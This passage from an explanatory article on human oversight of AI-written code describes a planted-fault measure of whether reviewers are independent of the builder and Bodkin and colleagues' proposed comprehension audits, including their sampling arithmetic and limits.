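A ratio of 1 would mean the reviewer is independent of the builder. If the reviewer misses 60% of the agent's faults and 40% of the planted ones, the ratio is 1.5. Planted faults might also keep reviewers alert, in line with Parasuraman and Manzey's findings.

This is a good idea but hard to carry out. With 50 faults of each kind, the 20-point difference in that example would have a margin of error of about 19 points, and few teams have 50 known faults from an agent to test with. The planted faults would also have to be about as hard to find as the agent's own. Ghanem presents the measure as a way to test the article's claims and has no results for human reviewers.

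### Asking people to explain how their work fails

Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits*, which test whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it. The audits are for companies that develop the most advanced AI models, where AI now writes most of the new code. An auditor picks a piece of work, studies it, and calls in the people responsible at short notice for a session of up to about 90 minutes. They have to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it fails. They may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions.

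At least one person has to be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work. If nobody can, the company must stop releasing anything that depends on that work until someone understands it. Individuals face no penalty, because people who expect to be punished would have a reason to hide what they don't know. Bodkin and colleagues also expect the prospect of an audit to make people check more carefully. They cite a 1996 study by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

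Auditors wouldn't have to examine everything. If a share *f* of the work would fail an audit, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen audits fails is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *f* = 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. With *f* = 5%, the same chance takes 90 audits. A modest programme would therefore reveal that many teams in a company no longer understand their own work, but it could easily miss the one team that doesn't understand the payment code.

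Asking how something fails is the part of the audit most relevant to unhappy paths. If an auditor asks the shop's developers how their retry fails, they might answer that it tries three times and then cancels the order. This is true, but it isn't the unhappy path that costs customers money. The auditor would need to know about late replies to ask a follow-up question. The proposal lets auditors prepare with AI, so an auditor who relied on the same model as the developers could overlook the same failure.

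Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tried these audits in practice, and they expect the grading rules to need more work. They suggest starting with a pilot at an AI company in which a failed audit wouldn't stop a release. To test whether the audits help with unmentioned failures, those running the pilot could include some systems with a known fault of this kind and count how often the developers, the auditor or neither brought it up.
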